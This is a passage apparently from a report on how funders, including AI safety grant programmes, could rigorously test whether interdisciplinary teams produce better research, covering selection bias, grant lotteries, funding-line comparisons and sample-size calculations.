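| *Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* | The authors' disciplines | More citations |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords from AI safety and AI ethics | Mixed papers are rare |

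### Why mixed teams may only look better

Even where mixed-discipline work receives more citations, this does not show that mixing disciplines made it better, because nobody assigned scientists to teams at random. A well-known scientist with a permanent job can more easily take on a slow project with people from another field, and would probably receive many citations anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing several papers by the same scientist, but that scientist may still save their most promising ideas for their most ambitious collaborations.

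Some mixed teams also break up before they publish anything, which lowers the number of papers but not the average number of citations per paper.

Funders' choices also distort the comparison. Suppose that mixed and single-discipline proposals are equally good on average, but reviewers are harder on the mixed ones and fund 14.7 per cent of them, compared with 20.5 per cent of the others. The mixed winners have then had to meet a higher standard. If quality in both groups follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that about two thirds of proposals lie within 20 points of the average, and reviewers rank the proposals correctly within each group, the average mixed winner will be 3.6 points better than the average single-discipline winner. An evaluation of the winners would wrongly attribute this difference to mixing disciplines rather than to the reviewers' bias.

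The distortion can also work against mixed teams. If a funder wants more mixed teams and accepts weaker proposals from them, the mixed projects it funds may look worse than its other projects even when mixing disciplines helps.

### Drawing lots among near-equal proposals

A funder could avoid much of this by using chance at the point where its own judgement runs out. Reviewers can usually identify a few outstanding proposals and some hopeless ones, but they can't reliably separate a proposal that scores 71 from one that scores 69. The test would work like this:

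1. Reviewers fund the outstanding proposals, reject the hopeless ones and set aside the rest as near-equals.
2. The funder draws lots among the near-equals, separately for mixed and single-discipline teams.
3. Every team in the draw agrees to report on its work for five years, with or without a grant.
4. Judges who don't know which teams won then score the usefulness of what each team did, from 0 to 100.

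Let *M*₁ and *M*₀ be the average scores of mixed teams with and without a grant, and *S*₁ and *S*₀ the same averages for single-discipline teams. The extra benefit of funding a mixed team is

*D* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

Comparing teams that win a grant lottery with teams that lose it accounts for additionality, because a team that would have done the work anyway adds nothing to the estimated benefit of a grant. It also keeps differences in talent from biasing the result, since talented teams are as likely to win as any others.

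A funder that dislikes lotteries could instead compare proposals just above its funding line with those just below it. Only a few proposals are close enough to the line to be nearly equal in quality, and if the funder uses a wider band, it will be comparing good proposals with worse ones.

Either test needs far more projects than one AI safety programme provides. Take Britain's systemic safety competition, which shortlisted 82 proposals and funded 20. Suppose the institute had treated all 82 as near-equals, that half of the shortlist and half of the winners were mixed teams, and that usefulness scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. By the usual standard, a test is large enough if it would detect a real difference four times out of five. The smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

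2.8 × 20 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + …),

where each *n* is the number of projects in one of the groups.

| Comparison | Size of each group | Smallest difference it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or no grant, close to the funding line | 10 and 10 | 25 points |
| Grant or no grant, by lottery | 20 and 62 | 14 points |
| Extra benefit of funding mixed teams, by lottery | 10, 31, 10 and 31 | 29 points |
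| The same, in a much larger lottery | 500 in each of four groups | 5 points |

The third row addresses the funder's question, but it shows that the British lottery could reliably detect only an improvement of 29 points, enough to lift an average project above about 92 per cent of the others. If mixing disciplines had a more believable benefit of five points, the lottery would almost certainly fail to detect it, and the funder might wrongly conclude that mixing made no difference.

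To detect a benefit of five points, a funder would need about 2,000 near-equal proposals and 1,000 grants. At £200,000 each, the grants would cost £200 million, more than seven times the value of the whole Alignment Project. Several countries could instead pool their results, if they agreed in advance on what counts as a mixed team and how to score usefulness. A more precise measure would also help, because halving the standard deviation would cut the number of projects needed by three quarters.

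Larger science funders may already have the data to compare applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line. The Australian programme received roughly 3,500 proposals a year and funded 15 to 20 per cent of them. If it kept its reviewers' scores, researchers could follow up both groups. The results would concern science in general rather than AI safety, but they would still be better evidence than citation counts for self-selected teams.

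Even if grants were awarded by lottery, a high value of *D* could reflect the subjects that mixed teams may propose rather than the mix of disciplines. To test the effect of the mix itself, a funder could fund a group of single-discipline teams, then offer a randomly chosen half of them an introduction to a researcher from another field and the money to pay for that person's time. Canada's reserved call already offered applicants introductions, though not at random.

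The evaluators would have to compare all the teams offered a partner, including those that refused, with all the teams that weren't, because the teams that accept are probably the keenest. With 82 funded teams, 41 in each group, they could usually detect a difference of about 12 points. If only half of the teams offered a partner accepted, having one would need to raise a team's score by about 25 points to produce that difference.
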